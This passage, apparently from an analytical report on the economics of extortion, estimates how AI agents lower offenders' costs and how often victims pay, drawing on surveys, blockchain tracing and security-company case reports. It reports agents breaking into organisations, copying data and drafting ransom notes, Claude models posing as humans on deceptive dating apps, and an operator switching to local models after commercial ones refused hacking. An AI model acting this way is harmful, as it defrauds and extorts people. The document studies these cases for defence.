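Surveys give a rough idea of how many child victims stay silent. Between 3.5% and 5% of people have experienced sextortion before adulthood, according to *Trends in Financial Sextortion*, an analysis of NCMEC reports. About 4 million Americans turn 18 each year, so 140,000 to 200,000 of them would have been victims. If the rate stays constant, that is also the number of new child victims each year. The FBI received 5,151 extortion complaints in 2025 from people aged 17 or under, or one for every 27 to 39 victims.

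The gap for financial sextortion is probably smaller. In older surveys, offenders mostly wanted more images or a relationship, and a child threatened by a former boyfriend may not think to report it to the FBI. Some parents also complain on a child's behalf and give their own age. But even if only a quarter of the survey victims faced a demand for money, the FBI would hear from about one in seven to one in ten of them.

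The ledger can't fill this gap, because many victims don't pay in cryptocurrency. Across all crimes, complainants aged 17 or under made 31% of their reported payments by gift or prepaid card and 10% in cryptocurrency, so Bitcoin tracing alone would miss most of those payments.

An analyst also can't assume that the same factor corrects both the number of victims and their losses. Suppose one victim in ten complains, and those who complain lost $1,000 on average. Multiplying both complaints and reported losses by ten is right only if the silent victims also lost $1,000 on average. People who lost nothing may not complain, which would make the corrected loss total too high, while people who paid large sums out of shame may be especially unlikely to tell the police, which would make it too low.

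### Missing addresses and borrowed ones

Estimates from the Bitcoin ledger all start with addresses that analysts know belong to a criminal. Gomez, van Liebergen and Caballero (2023), in *Cybercrime Bitcoin Revenue Estimations*, measured how much money this approach can miss, using DeadBolt, ransomware that locks network storage devices. After a victim paid, DeadBolt's operators released the unlocking key on the ledger, and the researchers used those releases to find nearly every payment. They counted $2.47 million, 39 times the $63,000 they would have found by starting only from the addresses that two internet scanning services had recorded.

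For the median gang in the collection, analysts knew of only one address that had received money. The shortfall for such gangs may be even larger, but it would be wrong to multiply every published total by 39, because Chainalysis has far better coverage than one researcher with a scanner. It collects addresses from ransom notes, criminal forums and firms that help victims recover, according to the SANS Institute, a security training organisation. Chainalysis raised its 2024 estimate by 10% and its 2022 estimate by 24%. Similar revisions would bring the 2025 total to between $900 million and $1.02 billion. This is a minimum correction, because it still excludes payments that nobody ever identifies.

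The bluff study could estimate revenue from blocked emails only because the senders reused payment addresses. If every recipient had received a different address, the addresses in those emails would have had no payments, and the estimate would have been zero. An agent that writes a separate threat to each person could also give each one a separate address. Researchers who collect blocked spam would then find no revenue even while victims kept paying, so they would need addresses from people who had received a demand.

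Tracing can also produce totals that are too high. To spend Bitcoin from an address, the owner has to sign with a secret key. When one transaction spends from addresses A and B together, analysts infer that one owner holds both keys, and if another transaction spends from B and C, they add C to the group. This inference can fail when a criminal receives money at an exchange, which holds keys for its customers. The group can then include thousands or even millions of strangers' addresses. Paquet-Clouston and colleagues took steps to exclude such addresses, but some other studies did not. The effect on totals also varies between gangs, since the method found no additional addresses for 40% of the 141 criminal groups that Gomez and colleagues examined.

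All these totals are revenue, so they can't stand in for G in Herley's equation until an analyst deducts the criminals' costs.

### Outliers and invented victims

Survey estimates are unreliable when a few answers make up most of the total. If a survey asks 1,000 adults how much they lost to extortion last year, and 999 report no loss while one reports $50,000, the average is $50 per person, which scales up to $12.5 billion for 250 million adults. If that one person misremembered, misread the question or made up the loss, the estimate is wrong. Mistakes in the other direction can't cancel it out, because nobody reports a loss below zero.

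Complaint data have the same weakness. In 2025, 67 people in their twenties complained to the FBI about ransomware and reported losing $2,956,745, while 204 people in their thirties reported losing $821,075. The average loss was 11 times higher for the younger group, and one or two large cases probably account for most of the difference. The national total is also unstable. It was $59.6 million in 2023, $12.5 million in 2024 and $32.3 million in 2025, even though the number of ransomware complaints rose steadily. An analyst should therefore use the median where there is one, and otherwise check how much of the total comes from the largest few reports.

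Counts of claimed victims come from criminals who gain by looking successful. Arete, a firm that helps companies respond to attacks, told Chainalysis that in 2025 several gangs reposted old victims or copied names from other gangs' sites. If a tenth of the 2025 claims were false and all of the 2024 claims were true, the number of true claims would have risen by 35%, compared with 50% for all claims.

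Even accurate lists can mislead, because gangs tend to name companies that haven't paid. A list can therefore grow because more victims refuse, as a speaker on a SANS Institute live stream pointed out. Suppose a gang attacks 100 companies, 40 pay quietly and it names the other 60. The next year it attacks another 100, but 25 pay and it names 75. Its list has grown by 25% although the number of attacks hasn't changed. If all gangs had followed that pattern in 2025, a 50% rise in claimed victims would mean a 20% rise in attacks, and revenue per attack would have fallen by about 16% instead of a third.

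An analyst can remove the reposts by counting each company once across all leak sites and years. Identifying listed companies that no gang ever attacked is harder, because the analyst has to ask them, and a company that was attacked has reasons to deny it.

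## Measure which costs agents lower

An offender's profit depends on what victims pay and what the offender spends to get it. The comparison between a $20 failure and a $0.20 failure used invented figures, but researchers have timed or priced several stages of the work, so measurements can replace some of them. Comparing hours with dollars also requires a wage, assumed here to be $5 an hour for all human labour.

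The effect on an offender's profit depends on which stage agents make cheaper. The offender spends money on research, contact and conversation for every target, and these costs make up C in the equation. Cash-out, which turns a payment into spendable money, costs money only when somebody pays, so it comes out of G. Suppose an offender spends $20 of labour on each of 20 people, one of whom pays $500, and cash-out costs $100. The labour costs $400 in total, so the offender makes no profit. If agents cut the labour to $0.20 a person, it costs $4 in total, the offender makes $396, and cash-out accounts for 96% of the remaining costs.

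### Finding out who someone is

Heiding, Lermen and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Large Language Models' Capability to Launch Fully Automated Spear Phishing Campaigns*, timed themselves researching four people by hand and writing each a personal email. This took roughly 34 minutes per person, about 23 for research and 10 for writing, and cost $2.80. Their AI tool did both jobs for about four cents per person, one-seventieth as much. Its research was accurate and useful for 88% of the people it looked up, and it described the wrong person for 4%. All of these people had told the researchers their university and field of study, so they were easier to find than a stranger with a common name.

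People who post under pseudonyms are harder to research. Lermen, Swanson and colleagues (2026), in *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs*, tested whether agents could identify them. They took 338 users of Hacker News, a discussion site popular with programmers, who had linked to their own LinkedIn pages, removed the links, names and usernames, and gave an agent a summary of what was left. The agent named 226 people correctly (67%) and 25 wrongly, and gave no answer for about a quarter. Each attempt cost $1 to $4, or about $1.50 to $6 per correct name. The researchers say the same job could take a human investigator hours, and a skilled investigator earns far more than $5 an hour.

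People who link to their LinkedIn page are not trying to hide, and Lermen and colleagues warn that these profiles were much easier to identify than most. The agent identified between 25% and 52% of the people in two smaller sets of Reddit users. It also identified 9 of 33 scientists, as far as the researchers could check by hand, from interviews that the AI company Anthropic had published after removing some identifying details. If a quarter of attempts succeed at the same price per attempt, a correct name costs $4 to $16. That is still cheap compared with a $500 payment, but expensive if only 1 person in 100 pays. Some of the names will also be wrong, so people who have nothing to do with an account may receive threats about it.

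### Reading what an offender has stolen

Once criminals have copied someone's files, they have to find something in them worth money. Carlini and colleagues tested how well language models do this on half a million emails from 150 employees of Enron, an American energy company that collapsed in 2001.

The researchers first searched for passwords and card numbers. A conventional scanning tool searched all the emails for $1.50 and found just over 300 passwords, with just under 70% of its results correct. Searching the same emails with cheap language models cost $60 to $100, and one model found over 600 passwords with more than 95% correct. The researchers estimated that the extra money was worth spending only if a password was worth more than 40 cents.

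They then gave a stronger model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, each employee's emails and asked it to describe the people that employee wrote to. Without any hint, it reported that one man was having an affair with a coworker. It inferred this from his messages about groceries with one woman and secret meetings with another, a connection a keyword search would have missed. Running this model over the whole collection would have cost several thousand dollars.

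Reading every email at ten seconds each would take a person about 1,400 hours and cost around $6,900, or $46 per employee. If "several thousand" means $3,000, the model cost $20 per employee. So in early 2025 the best model was cheaper than a low-paid reader, but not by enough to transform the business. The model found one affair among 150 employees, and the offender would have had to pay to search the other 149 employees' email as well.

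That price has almost certainly fallen a lot. Carlini and colleagues note that GPT-4o mini found passwords better than the original GPT-4 had, at less than a hundredth of the price. A cheap model from late 2026 can probably analyze a mailbox as well as Claude 3.5 Sonnet did. If so, searching for an affair costs no more than searching for passwords did in 2025. That would be $60 to $100 for the collection, or 40 to 67 cents per employee, and less if cheap models have become cheaper too.

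The researchers also had a model listen to 680 recordings of Enron phone calls, about 23 hours of audio. For up to $15, it found three conversations that clearly incriminated the company, whereas paying a person to listen would have cost $115. Each find cost far more where secrets were rare. In a random sample of a million pictures from the web, processed at about a cent each, the researchers found 12 that contained sensitive financial information. That is more than $800 per picture, not counting the time they spent discarding photographs of mock credit cards. Cheap AI reading therefore helps an offender who already has one person's private files far more than one who is searching through public ones.

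### Writing the first message

Heiding and colleagues also measured how people respond to messages written by AI. They recruited 101 people, mostly through university flyers and mailing lists, and told them to expect targeted marketing emails. They randomly divided the participants into four groups and counted how many clicked the link in their email. The click rate was 12% for an ordinary phishing email, 54% for emails by human experts, 54% for emails by the AI tool, and 56% for AI emails that a person had checked.

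With about 25 people in each group, the true rates could be 20 percentage points higher or lower. The human experts also sent all 25 people in their group the same email about research opportunities, which suited a group of students and academics. A person can therefore match an AI with little effort when the targets have a lot in common, but an AI can do as well with a more varied group.

*A Large-Scale Study of Personalized Phishing using Large Language Models* (Czybik, Kouam and colleagues, 2026) found a smaller effect in a much larger experiment. The researchers started from people's email addresses, collected personal information about them and tested messages on 7,700 participants. Personalised messages nearly tripled the click rate compared with generic ones and cost about three US cents each, according to Phishing Tackle, a security company that summarised the results. For analysts,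 that near-tripling is a better estimate than the 4.5-fold increase among Heiding's volunteers, because the sample is 76 times as large.

A personalised email costs 60 to 300 times as much as a generic one, so a sender of bluff emails would not switch to personalised ones just to triple the response. For the same money, the sender could send generic emails to at least 60 times as many people. Switching would make sense only if the sender had run out of addresses or if personal details made people far more likely to pay. The experiments can't show whether people would pay, because they measured clicks on a link. Personalised messages make more sense for an offender who was already writing to people individually, because each message used to take ten minutes.

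### Keeping up the conversation

The largest measured example of agents talking to strangers comes from romance fraud. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes a Chinese studio that ran more than 20 dating apps and charged users to keep chatting. The studio advertised the apps as fully human, but Anthropic's Claude models played about three-quarters of the people on them. During two weeks in April 2026, more than 4,700 of these invented people talked to at least 25,000 real ones and produced about 2.36 million messages, an average of at most about 94 per user.

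If a person took a minute over each message, the work would have taken about 39,000 hours, or nearly 500 people working full time for the two weeks. The labour would have cost $8 per user. Anthropic does not say what the studio spent on AI. At a cent per message, the AI would have cost 94 cents per user, and at a tenth of a cent, 9 cents.

The studio still had to hire people. A quarter of the profiles belonged to gig workers, who made live video calls and followed users on social media to convince them that the app was genuine. The studio paid these workers for each message, call and follow. An extortionist whose victims ask for proof that they are talking to a real person would have the same expense, though an agent can do most of the typing before then.

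Agents can also negotiate ransoms with companies. Palo Alto Networks' *Global Incident Response Report 2026* (2026) covers more than 750 incidents that Unit 42, the security company's response team, handled in 2025. In one extortion case, the team's negotiators noticed that the replies were unusually consistent in tone, grammar and speed. They suspected AI or templates, and good templates would produce much the same pattern. Either way, the saving on labor matters less here, because a ransom of several hundred thousand dollars easily covers a few days of a negotiator's time. The gang benefits more from being able to run more negotiations at once.

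### Forged images in place of stolen ones

A sextortionist who wants a real image has to chat with many people who never send one. Suppose each chat takes two hours and one person in five sends an image. Each image then takes ten hours of chat, which costs $50 at $5 an hour. If forging one from an ordinary photograph costs 10 cents, the offender saves almost the whole $50 and can also threaten people who would never have sent a stranger anything.

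These prices are assumptions, and real and forged images differ in how much they frighten people. Someone who knows that a picture is fake may ignore the threat, or may pay anyway for fear that their family will believe it. But forgeries can be more profitable even if far fewer of them lead to a payment. If one real image in five leads to a payment and one forgery in 500 does, the offender spends $250 on real images for each payer, or $50 on forgeries. For each payer, the forgeries also threaten 499 people who don't pay, compared with four for the real images.

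### Breaking into organisations

Ransomware and data theft have a large fixed cost because somebody has to find a way in. Carlini and colleagues describe it with a simple equation:

value = (profit per exploit × number of people affected) − cost of finding the weakness and building the attack

If finding a software flaw that lets criminals break in costs $1,000 and each affected user is worth 50 cents to them, a program with 1,000 users brings in $500 and isn't worth attacking. If the cost drops to $90, the same program yields a profit of $410. Cheaper searching therefore exposes small, obscure programs that criminals used to ignore, just as a lower C exposes people with little money.

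The $90 comes from a test in which Carlini and colleagues had a model examine 200 little-used browser extensions. The test cost $270, or $90 for each of the three serious flaws it uncovered. The model reported 54 possible flaws, which the researchers had to check by hand, and only 19 were real. The $90 excludes the cost of this checking and of building an attack.

Four investigations since 2025 show how much of the work agents do outside the laboratory. Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report* (2025) describes a single criminal who used the company's coding agent against at least 17 organisations in about a month, including healthcare providers and emergency services. The agent searched for vulnerable systems, helped break in, copied data, used the victims' financial records to judge how much to demand, and drafted the ransom notes. The criminal set the goal and gave standing instructions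 on how to work. The demands ran from $75,000 to $500,000, but Anthropic gives no figure for payments, so the case is evidence about costs, not about revenue. Anthropic's 2026 report describes an affiliate of the ShinyHunters extortion group that broke into one software provider and took data belonging to about 200 of its customers, with agents doing nearly all the work.

AI played a much smaller part in a case from Palo Alto Networks' Unit 42. An unskilled criminal who had stolen sensitive data but had no plan for extorting anyone asked a language model for one. The criminal then recorded a video threat in bed, visibly drunk, reading the model's script off a screen. The model replaced an experienced extortionist's advice, so it reduced the skill needed more than the time. Unit 42 also found that the fastest quarter of intrusions in 2025 got from break-in to data theft in 1.2 hours, down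 from 4.8 the year before, although AI is only one possible reason. In Unit 42's *AI, Automation and Attacks* (2026), one of its directors says attacks that use AI are still at an early stage and have not yet had a major impact.

People did some of the work in the ransomware attack that Constantin reported as a solo effort by an agent. According to Sysdig's account in *JADEPUFFER* (Clark, 2026), the agent broke into a server, moved on to a company's database, encrypted 1,342 configuration records, deleted the originals and left a ransom note. When a login failed, it diagnosed and fixed the problem in 31 seconds. But Clark told CyberScoop that a person had chosen the victim and set up the servers behind the attack (*Sysdig clocks first documented case of agentic ransomware*, 2026). The agent also used a database password that did not come from the victim's systems, so someone had probably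 obtained it earlier.

The extortion itself was broken because the agent never saved the encryption key, so the company could not have recovered its records by paying. The Bitcoin address in the note is a standard example from Bitcoin's documentation, and Clark can't tell whether the agent made it up or the criminal controls it. Expel's *The “first” fully agentic ransomware is here, but we aren’t panicking (yet)* (2026) takes these mistakes as signs of an unskilled operator. Carlini and colleagues argue that errors matter little to criminals, since an agent that fails in 10% of attempts loses only 10% of the value. That is true when failures are independent, but an agent that gets one essential step wrong every time loses all the value, however little the rest of the attack cost. ZeroFox (2026), another security company, judged in mid-2026 that demands produced by agents were likely to be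 broken, and had not yet seen ready-made kits for such attacks on sale.

The largest of the four operations had the most trouble with its agents. Acronis' *BOSSAI*, published in November 2026, describes one person in Taiwan who ran 12 agents against hundreds of organisations in 11 countries, with confirmed breaches at universities and emergency services. Commercial models helped build the system but repeatedly refused to do the hacking, so the operator had to use weaker models on local machines. These made more mistakes, skipped targets a person might have chosen, and produced more material than the operator could handle. Acronis presumes the aim was money.

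Refusals seem to add more to the cost of hacking than to the cost of conversation. In the dating apps, Claude stayed in character in effectively every exchange that Anthropic sampled. The price of conversation should therefore follow the price of ordinary chatbots, while the price of hacking depends partly on how good the models without safeguards are.

All four accounts come from companies that sell AI or security, and they describe criminals who were caught or left their systems exposed. More careful criminals may be getting better results. Even so, in most of the accounts the agents did the searching, copying and writing, and a person chose the aim and often the victims.

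### Payment and cash-out

At the payment stage, agents could take over the live chats in which ransomware gangs help victims buy cryptocurrency. But the victim still has to find the money, get it past the bank and send it, and the extortionist's lower staffing costs don't make those steps easier.

Cash-out depends even less on labour. A criminal needs an account that the police can't connect to them, an exchange that doesn't check who its customers are, or a mule willing to risk moving the money. Because each mule can make only a transfer or two, collecting from ten times as many payers could take ten times as many mules. If more extortionists compete for the same helpers, the price of cash-out may rise. Similarly, the dating studio could create thousands of fake people, but it still needed the Apple and Google app stores to reach users and payment processors to collect their money.

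### Adding up the stages

An extortionist who picks people individually and works by hand spends 34 minutes on research and a first message, and about 94 minutes on a conversation as long as those in the dating apps. Adding these measured stages gives a cost of around $11 per target. With agents, the same work costs between 13 and 98 cents, depending on the price of a message. At a gain of $500 per payer, this moves the break-even density from about 1 in 48 to between 1 in 500 and 1 in 3,700. If the offender passes 2% of targets to a person at $20 each, as in the earlier example, the cost with agents rises by 40 cents per target, which roughly quadruples the lowest estimate and adds about 40% to the highest.

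The table gives costs per target, with human labour at $5 an hour.

| Stage | Human labour | Agents | Basis for the figures | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing a victim | Not measured | Not measured | A person chose the victim in the case Clark describes; agents searched for targets in others | Falls for long lists, less for single large targets |
| Research on a named person | $1.95 | Under 4 cents | Heiding and colleagues; four people timed | Falls sharply |
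| Identifying an anonymous person | Hours of skilled work | $1 to $4 per attempt | Lermen and colleagues; easier profiles than most | Falls sharply |
| Searching a stolen mailbox | About $46 | About $20 in 2025, perhaps 50 cents in late 2026 | Carlini and colleagues; assumed reading speed and later price | Falls sharply |
| Breaking into an organisation | Not measured | Not measured | Four investigations by companies | Falls, but agents fail often |
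| Mass-mailed first message | 0.01 to 0.05 cents | About the same | Spam prices | Barely changes |
| Personal first message | 85 cents | 3 to 4 cents, including research | Heiding and colleagues; Czybik and colleagues | Falls sharply |
| Conversation | About $8 | 9 to 94 cents | Message counts from Anthropic; assumed typing time and price | Falls sharply, except for live video |
| Obtaining an intimate image | $50 | 10 cents for a forgery | Both figures assumed | Probably falls sharply |
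| Payment | Some staff time | Slightly less staff time | Reasoning only | Barely changes |
| Cash-out | A share of each payment | The same share, or more | Reasoning only | Barely changes, and could rise |

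## Estimate how often victims will pay

An extortion victim has a reason to pay only if they believe that the extortionist will otherwise carry out the threat, and that paying will stop it. Cheap agents make the threat more believable, because carrying it out takes hardly any work. But they also make it easy for the extortionist to keep the data and demand more money later, so victims have less reason to believe that paying will end the extortion.

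### How belief limits the price

Economists studied this problem in kidnapping long before ransomware was common. *To pay or not* (Cartwright, Hernandez-Castro and Cartwright, 2019) adapts two kidnapping models to ransomware, Reinhard Selten's from 1977 and Harvey Lapan and Todd Sandler's from 1988.

In Selten's model, the criminal demands a sum for files that are worth W to the victim, and the victim replies with an offer. The further the offer falls below the demand, the likelier the criminal is to destroy the files out of anger. Let a be the chance of destruction that the victim expects after offering nothing. If the criminal runs almost no risk of arrest, the highest demand that the victim will meet in full is:

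highest demand = W × a / (1 + a)

For a victim whose files are worth $10,000, that is $3,333 if a is 0.5 and $909 if a is 0.1. If a is zero, the victim pays nothing, because a calm criminal gains nothing by destroying the files and would rather accept a dollar. Criminals therefore profit from seeming a little irrational. Cartwright and colleagues stress that a is what the victim perceives, which may be far from the truth.

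A sextortionist who works by hand loses time by sending a victim's pictures to forty relatives, and earns nothing from it. An agent could send them for a few cents, so a victim who knows that an agent is involved should expect a higher value of *a*. But the offender still has other reasons to hold back, because publishing the pictures gives up the chance of a later payment and creates evidence for the police.

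The criminal's promise to return the files matters just as much. Cartwright and colleagues extend Selten's model to a criminal who can take the money and keep the files locked. If returning them takes any money or effort and arrest is unlikely, the criminal won't do it, and the victim, foreseeing this, won't pay. In a milder version, the victim expects the criminal to break the promise with probability b, and the highest demand shrinks by that proportion. With a at 0.5 and b at 0.4, the $3,333 falls to $2,000. *Ransomware Negotiation* (2025) also uses separate terms for trust in the attacker and the credibility of the threat.

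Gangs can overcome this distrust by building a reputation. Cartwright and colleagues conclude that a gang with many victims does best by returning the files of everyone who pays. Ransomware victims can check whether their files open again, but people who pay for silence can't check whether the offender kept a copy, and keeping one is free.

A group also needs a lasting name to build a reputation. *Awkward Adolescence*, by GuidePoint Security, a company that helps ransomware victims, concludes that small, immature groups are much likelier to deceive victims and demand money again. Such groups may be growing in number. *Fewer Ransomware Victims Pay. Those Who Do Pay More, GuidePoint Finds* (Hinton, 2026) reports that GuidePoint counted a record 112 active groups in the third quarter of 2026, up from 76 a year earlier. If AI agents help more beginners take up extortion, victims will have less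 reason to trust the extortionists who contact them.

Lapan and Sandler model the decision whether to attack at all. In the ransomware version, the potential victim first spends money on prevention, and the criminal then attacks if the expected ransom exceeds the expected cost of failure, as in Herley's equation. Each victim who refuses to pay makes the next attack less attractive, but this mostly benefits other people. Cartwright and colleagues argue that this justifies outside intervention, because victims deciding alone will pay too often.

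### What happened when Cl0p attacked more companies

The Cl0p gang's campaigns are the nearest thing to a test of scale. Since 2021 the gang has repeatedly exploited flaws in software that companies use to store or transfer files, copied data from every customer it could reach, and demanded money from each of them without locking anything. The first five rows of the table come from *Why Zero-Day Downstream Mass Data Extortion Campaigns are Losing Their Bite*, published in February 2026 by Coveware, a company that handles extortion cases for victims and has estimated how many paid. The last row uses GuidePoint's figures, as reported by Hinton. The number of payers is the payment rate multiplied by the number of victims.

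| Software and date | Organisations affected | Payment rate | Payers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accellion, early 2021 | More than 100 | About 25% | 25 or more |
| GoAnywhere, March 2023 | 100–150 | Close to 20% | 20–30 |
| MOVEit, mid-2023 | 2,000–3,000 | About 2.5% | 50–75 |
| Cleo, 2024 | Several hundred | None recorded | None recorded |
| Oracle E-Business Suite, 2025 | Hundreds | Very low, no figure | Unknown |
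| Windchill, 2026 | About 71 named | None confirmed | None confirmed |

Cl0p's second campaign of 2023 reached about 20 times as many organisations as its first, and about two and a half times as many paid. If that relationship held generally, attacking ten times as many organisations would roughly double the number of payers. Cl0p's next campaign did far worse, so even a doubling may be an overestimate.

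Other things changed besides scale. The MOVEit count includes organisations that were only indirectly affected, and many victims could work out for themselves what the gang had copied. The Cleo data was not very sensitive. "None recorded" also covers only Coveware's own cases, and the company doesn't say how many Cleo victims it advised. If it advised 30 and the true payment rate was 5%, there would be a 21% chance that none of them paid.

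The Oracle campaign is a better test, because its victims mostly couldn't tell what had been stolen and the data was often sensitive. Conditions were similar in 2021, when a quarter of victims paid, but Coveware saw some of the lowest engagement of any Cl0p campaign in the Oracle case. By then companies had learned that paying doesn't remove their legal duty to notify people and hardly reduces the risk of lawsuits. The series therefore reflects both scale and learning, and an analyst can't separate their effects.

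The pattern is similar for Qilin, a gang that usually locks files. GuidePoint Security's *GRIT Q2 2026 Ransomware and Cyber Threat Insights* (2026) reports 65 payments to Qilin in the first half of 2025 and 43 in the first half of 2026, based on data from TRM Labs, which traces cryptocurrency. Qilin's claimed victims doubled from 326 to 659 over the same period, so payments fell from 20 to 6.5 per 100 claimed victims. Tracers may still find more of the recent payments, but even a quarter more would raise the 2026 rate only to about 8. GuidePoint suspects that many of the newer attacks did too little damage to make victims pay, since its clients tend to pay only when they have lost their backups.

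Attacking in bulk doesn't always lower the payment rate, though. Akira broke into hundreds of companies through one flaw in SonicWall's network devices and locked their files. Coveware's *Insider Threats Loom while Ransom Payment Rates Plummet* (2025) describes this high-volume approach to mid-sized companies as low-cost, with lower demands and a higher payment rate than average. Akira's victims were paying to get their businesses running again, whereas Cl0p's were paying for a promise that their stolen data wouldn't be published.

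### Payment rates at companies

Coveware publishes the payment rate among its own clients every quarter. The table shows the five most recent quarters.

| Quarter | All cases | Data theft only |
|---|---|---|
| Q3 2025 | 23% | 19% |
| Q4 2025 | About 20% | About 25% |
| Q1 2026 | 23% | Low, no figure |
| Q2 2026 | Record low, no figure | 15% |
| Q3 2026 | Up slightly | Up slightly |

In a passage about data theft, Coveware reports that nearly 80% of incidents in the third quarter of 2026 ended without a payment. A payment rate of roughly one in five is a fair summary of the whole period.

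Coveware argues that locking files puts more pressure on victims than stealing data, but its payment rates for late 2025 don't clearly show this. In the fourth quarter, 68% of its cases involved locked files. If victims in the other 32% paid at a rate of 25%, those with locked files must have paid at about 18% to produce the overall average of 20%. A quarter earlier, victims with locked files paid more often. Differences this small may well be chance, so the near-zero rates seem to be a feature of mass campaigns more than of data theft in general.

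Data theft can still be very profitable when the gang puts work into each victim. Average payments in Coveware's cases jumped to $1.88 million in the second quarter of 2026, while the median fell to $150,000. Coveware's *Adverse cyber extortions are more common than commonly advised* attributes the jump mainly to the Silent Ransom Group, which stole confidential client records from prominent law firms by deceiving staff in person or over the phone. Hinton reports that traced payments to ShinyHunters averaged about $600,000 per victim in 2026. In the Windchill thefts, Cl0p stole mostly engineering files, which put less legal pressure on a company than customers' personal data does. Agents might supply the labour for a gang to give thousands of victims the attention that Silent Ransom gives a law firm.

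### Why published rates disagree

Other sources give payment rates from 21% to 50%, mostly because they count different victims.

GuidePoint's clients resemble Coveware's. Hinton reports that 50% of GuidePoint's clients paid in the third quarter of 2025 (about 9 of 18 cases) and just under 21% a year later (about 6 of 29). With so few cases, the underlying rate could have been from 26% to 74% in 2025 and from 8% to 40% in 2026. The fall is probably real, but its size is very uncertain. GuidePoint also says its cases are unusually severe and many of its clients have insurance, both of which could affect the rate.

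Chainalysis's estimate for 2025 is 28%, which *Total Ransomware Payments Stagnate for Second Consecutive Year, While Attacks Escalate* calls "potentially" an all-time low. The estimate appears to be based on the victims that gangs claim, and gangs often leave out those who pay. If it means 28 payments for every 100 claimed victims, and no payer appears on a leak site, then 28 of every 128 victims paid, or 22%. That would match Coveware's rate, but this reading of Chainalysis's method is a guess. Chainalysis's rate was 62.8% in 2024 and 78.9% in 2022, according to TechRadar's *Ransomware payments drop to record low, even as attacks surge*. Coveware's rate was mostly between 25% and 35% before its recent fall, so the two series don't belong on the same chart.

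Sophos' *The State of Ransomware 2026* (2026) gives a payment rate of 48%, but only among organisations whose data the attackers locked. Attackers locked data at 1,214 of the 2,158 organisations surveyed, all of which ransomware had hit in the previous year. If 48% of those 1,214 paid and nobody else did, about 27% of all the organisations paid. The surveyed group still differs from Coveware's clients, because 41% of the attacks in the survey were stopped before any data was locked, and few of those victims would have needed a negotiator.

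The survey also covers only organisations with 100 to 5,000 employees, while 38% of Coveware's cases in late 2025 involved companies with 11 to 100. Payment rates also differ by sector. Among organisations with locked data, 72% of state and local governments paid, compared with 32% of retailers.

*Deception in Double Extortion Ransomware Attacks* (Meurs, Cartwright and colleagues, 2023) analysed 452 attacks that organisations had reported to the Dutch police or to a response firm, and found that 119 victims, or 27.8%, had paid, which is close to the survey's 27%. The 27.8% probably leaves out cases with an unknown outcome.

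An analyst estimating how many companies will pay should therefore use a payment rate that applies to the kind of companies being counted. For companies that have hired a negotiator, 20% to 25% is reasonable. For all companies with locked data, including those that never call for help, the survey suggests about half. Multiplying the 48% by the number of claimed victims would be a mistake, because that list leaves out many payers and includes companies whose files were never locked.

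### What payment for silence buys

Companies have had several chances to learn that they can't trust criminals to keep stolen data secret. When police took over LockBit's systems in February 2024, they found data the gang had promised victims it would delete. Many advisers had recommended paying because they thought LockBit had a strong financial incentive to keep its word. In June 2026 a group called Icarus stole customer records through Klue, a software company. Someone reportedly paid to have the data deleted, but Coveware says another criminal group still had samples and the victims' names.

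In the third quarter of 2026, somebody leaked the Silent Ransom Group's internal chats, which identified several victims that had paid to keep their incidents private, according to Coveware's *The Silent Ransom Group Leak Shows Why Paying for Silence Fails* (2026). Even a gang that wants to keep its promise of silence can't guarantee that nobody will steal or leak its records.

These cases don't show how often paying fails, and Coveware gives no failure rate. Coveware's *Patch management goes from hard, to ludicrous in the agentic AI era* (2026) explains that a second demand or a leak can come months or even a year after payment, which makes the rate hard to measure. A gang may look reliable only because not enough time has passed, so b in the model is likely to be higher than recent experience suggests.

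Agents make it easier to demand money from the same victim again. A person has to reread the files and reopen each conversation, while an agent could do this for every past payer by processing a few pages of text for each. If enough offenders did so, victims would learn to expect it and fewer would pay the first time. But a single offender has little reason to hold back, because most of the lost trust would hurt other offenders.

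### Whether personal detail raises payment

Meurs and colleagues provide the best available measurement of how proof affects whether victims pay. Where they were fairly confident that the gang had stolen data, 37.5% of victims paid, 1.3 times the rate of 28.9% where they were fairly confident that it hadn't. Part of the difference may come from which victims the gang chose, since opening demands averaged about €3.0 million in the first group and €0.5 million in the second.

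Two of their cases show that telling victims which files were stolen can help or hurt the criminal. Both victims had backups and received a list of the files. One saw customer data on the list and paid to keep it private. The other decided the files were unimportant and refused to pay, and the gang published them.

In the model, a better-informed criminal could collect from more victims. Suppose one victim in five values secrecy at $10,000 and the rest at $1,000, with a at 0.5. A criminal who can't tell them apart earns most by demanding $3,333 from everyone. Only 20% pay, so 100 victims bring in about $67,000. A criminal who knows how much each victim values secrecy can also collect $333 from each of the other 80, which raises the payment rate to 100% and income to about $93,000. Meurs, Cartwright and Cartwright point out in *Double-sided Information Asymmetry in Double Extortion Ransomware*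 that attackers find it hard to judge the value of stolen files. An agent that reads the files makes that easier.

Gangs have begun to try this. GuidePoint believes that FulcrumSec, a data-theft group, used a language model to analyse a victim's complicated database during a negotiation, because the analysis was faster and more skilled than the group's usual work. The group then had little reason to lower its price. Infosecurity Magazine's *Ransomware Payments Decline 8% as Attacks Surge 50%* reports Chainalysis's suggestion that targeted threats may be helping to raise the median payment. Neither example shows that more victims paid, and the payment rates Coveware recorded stayed near their lowest levels during the same months. For companies, it is sensible to assume that payment rates rise by a factor of up to 1.3. Studies of personalised messages found a tripling in clicks, not payments,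 so a tripling is at most an upper limit for individuals.

### Whether forgeries lower it

Criminals can also lie about what they hold. Meurs and colleagues found cases where the gang claimed to have stolen data but probably hadn't. Their model predicts that criminals will claim theft even when they haven't stolen anything, since the claim is easy to make and some victims believe it. If every gang makes the claim, victims can't use it to tell whether their data was stolen. In four cases where the gang offered no proof, the victims doubted the claim. Two still paid because their backups were inadequate, and the gang published nothing from the two who refused.

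If half of all claims are true, a victim with no other information should value silence at half of what it would be worth if the claim were certainly true. If only one in ten is true, the value falls to a tenth. Cheap bluffing therefore hurts criminals who really have damaging information, and exposing bluffs could help them. Meurs and colleagues warn that policies that make false claims costlier for criminals can have unintended consequences, presumably because the remaining claims become more convincing.

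Forged intimate images work differently because the offender can publish a forgery, so the victim has to judge whether other people will believe it. As forgeries become familiar, more victims may decide that friends and employers will dismiss the images, and someone with a real image in circulation can say that it is fake. This should lower payments over time, but no one has measured how fast, and frightened young teenagers may not reason this way.

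### How often individuals pay

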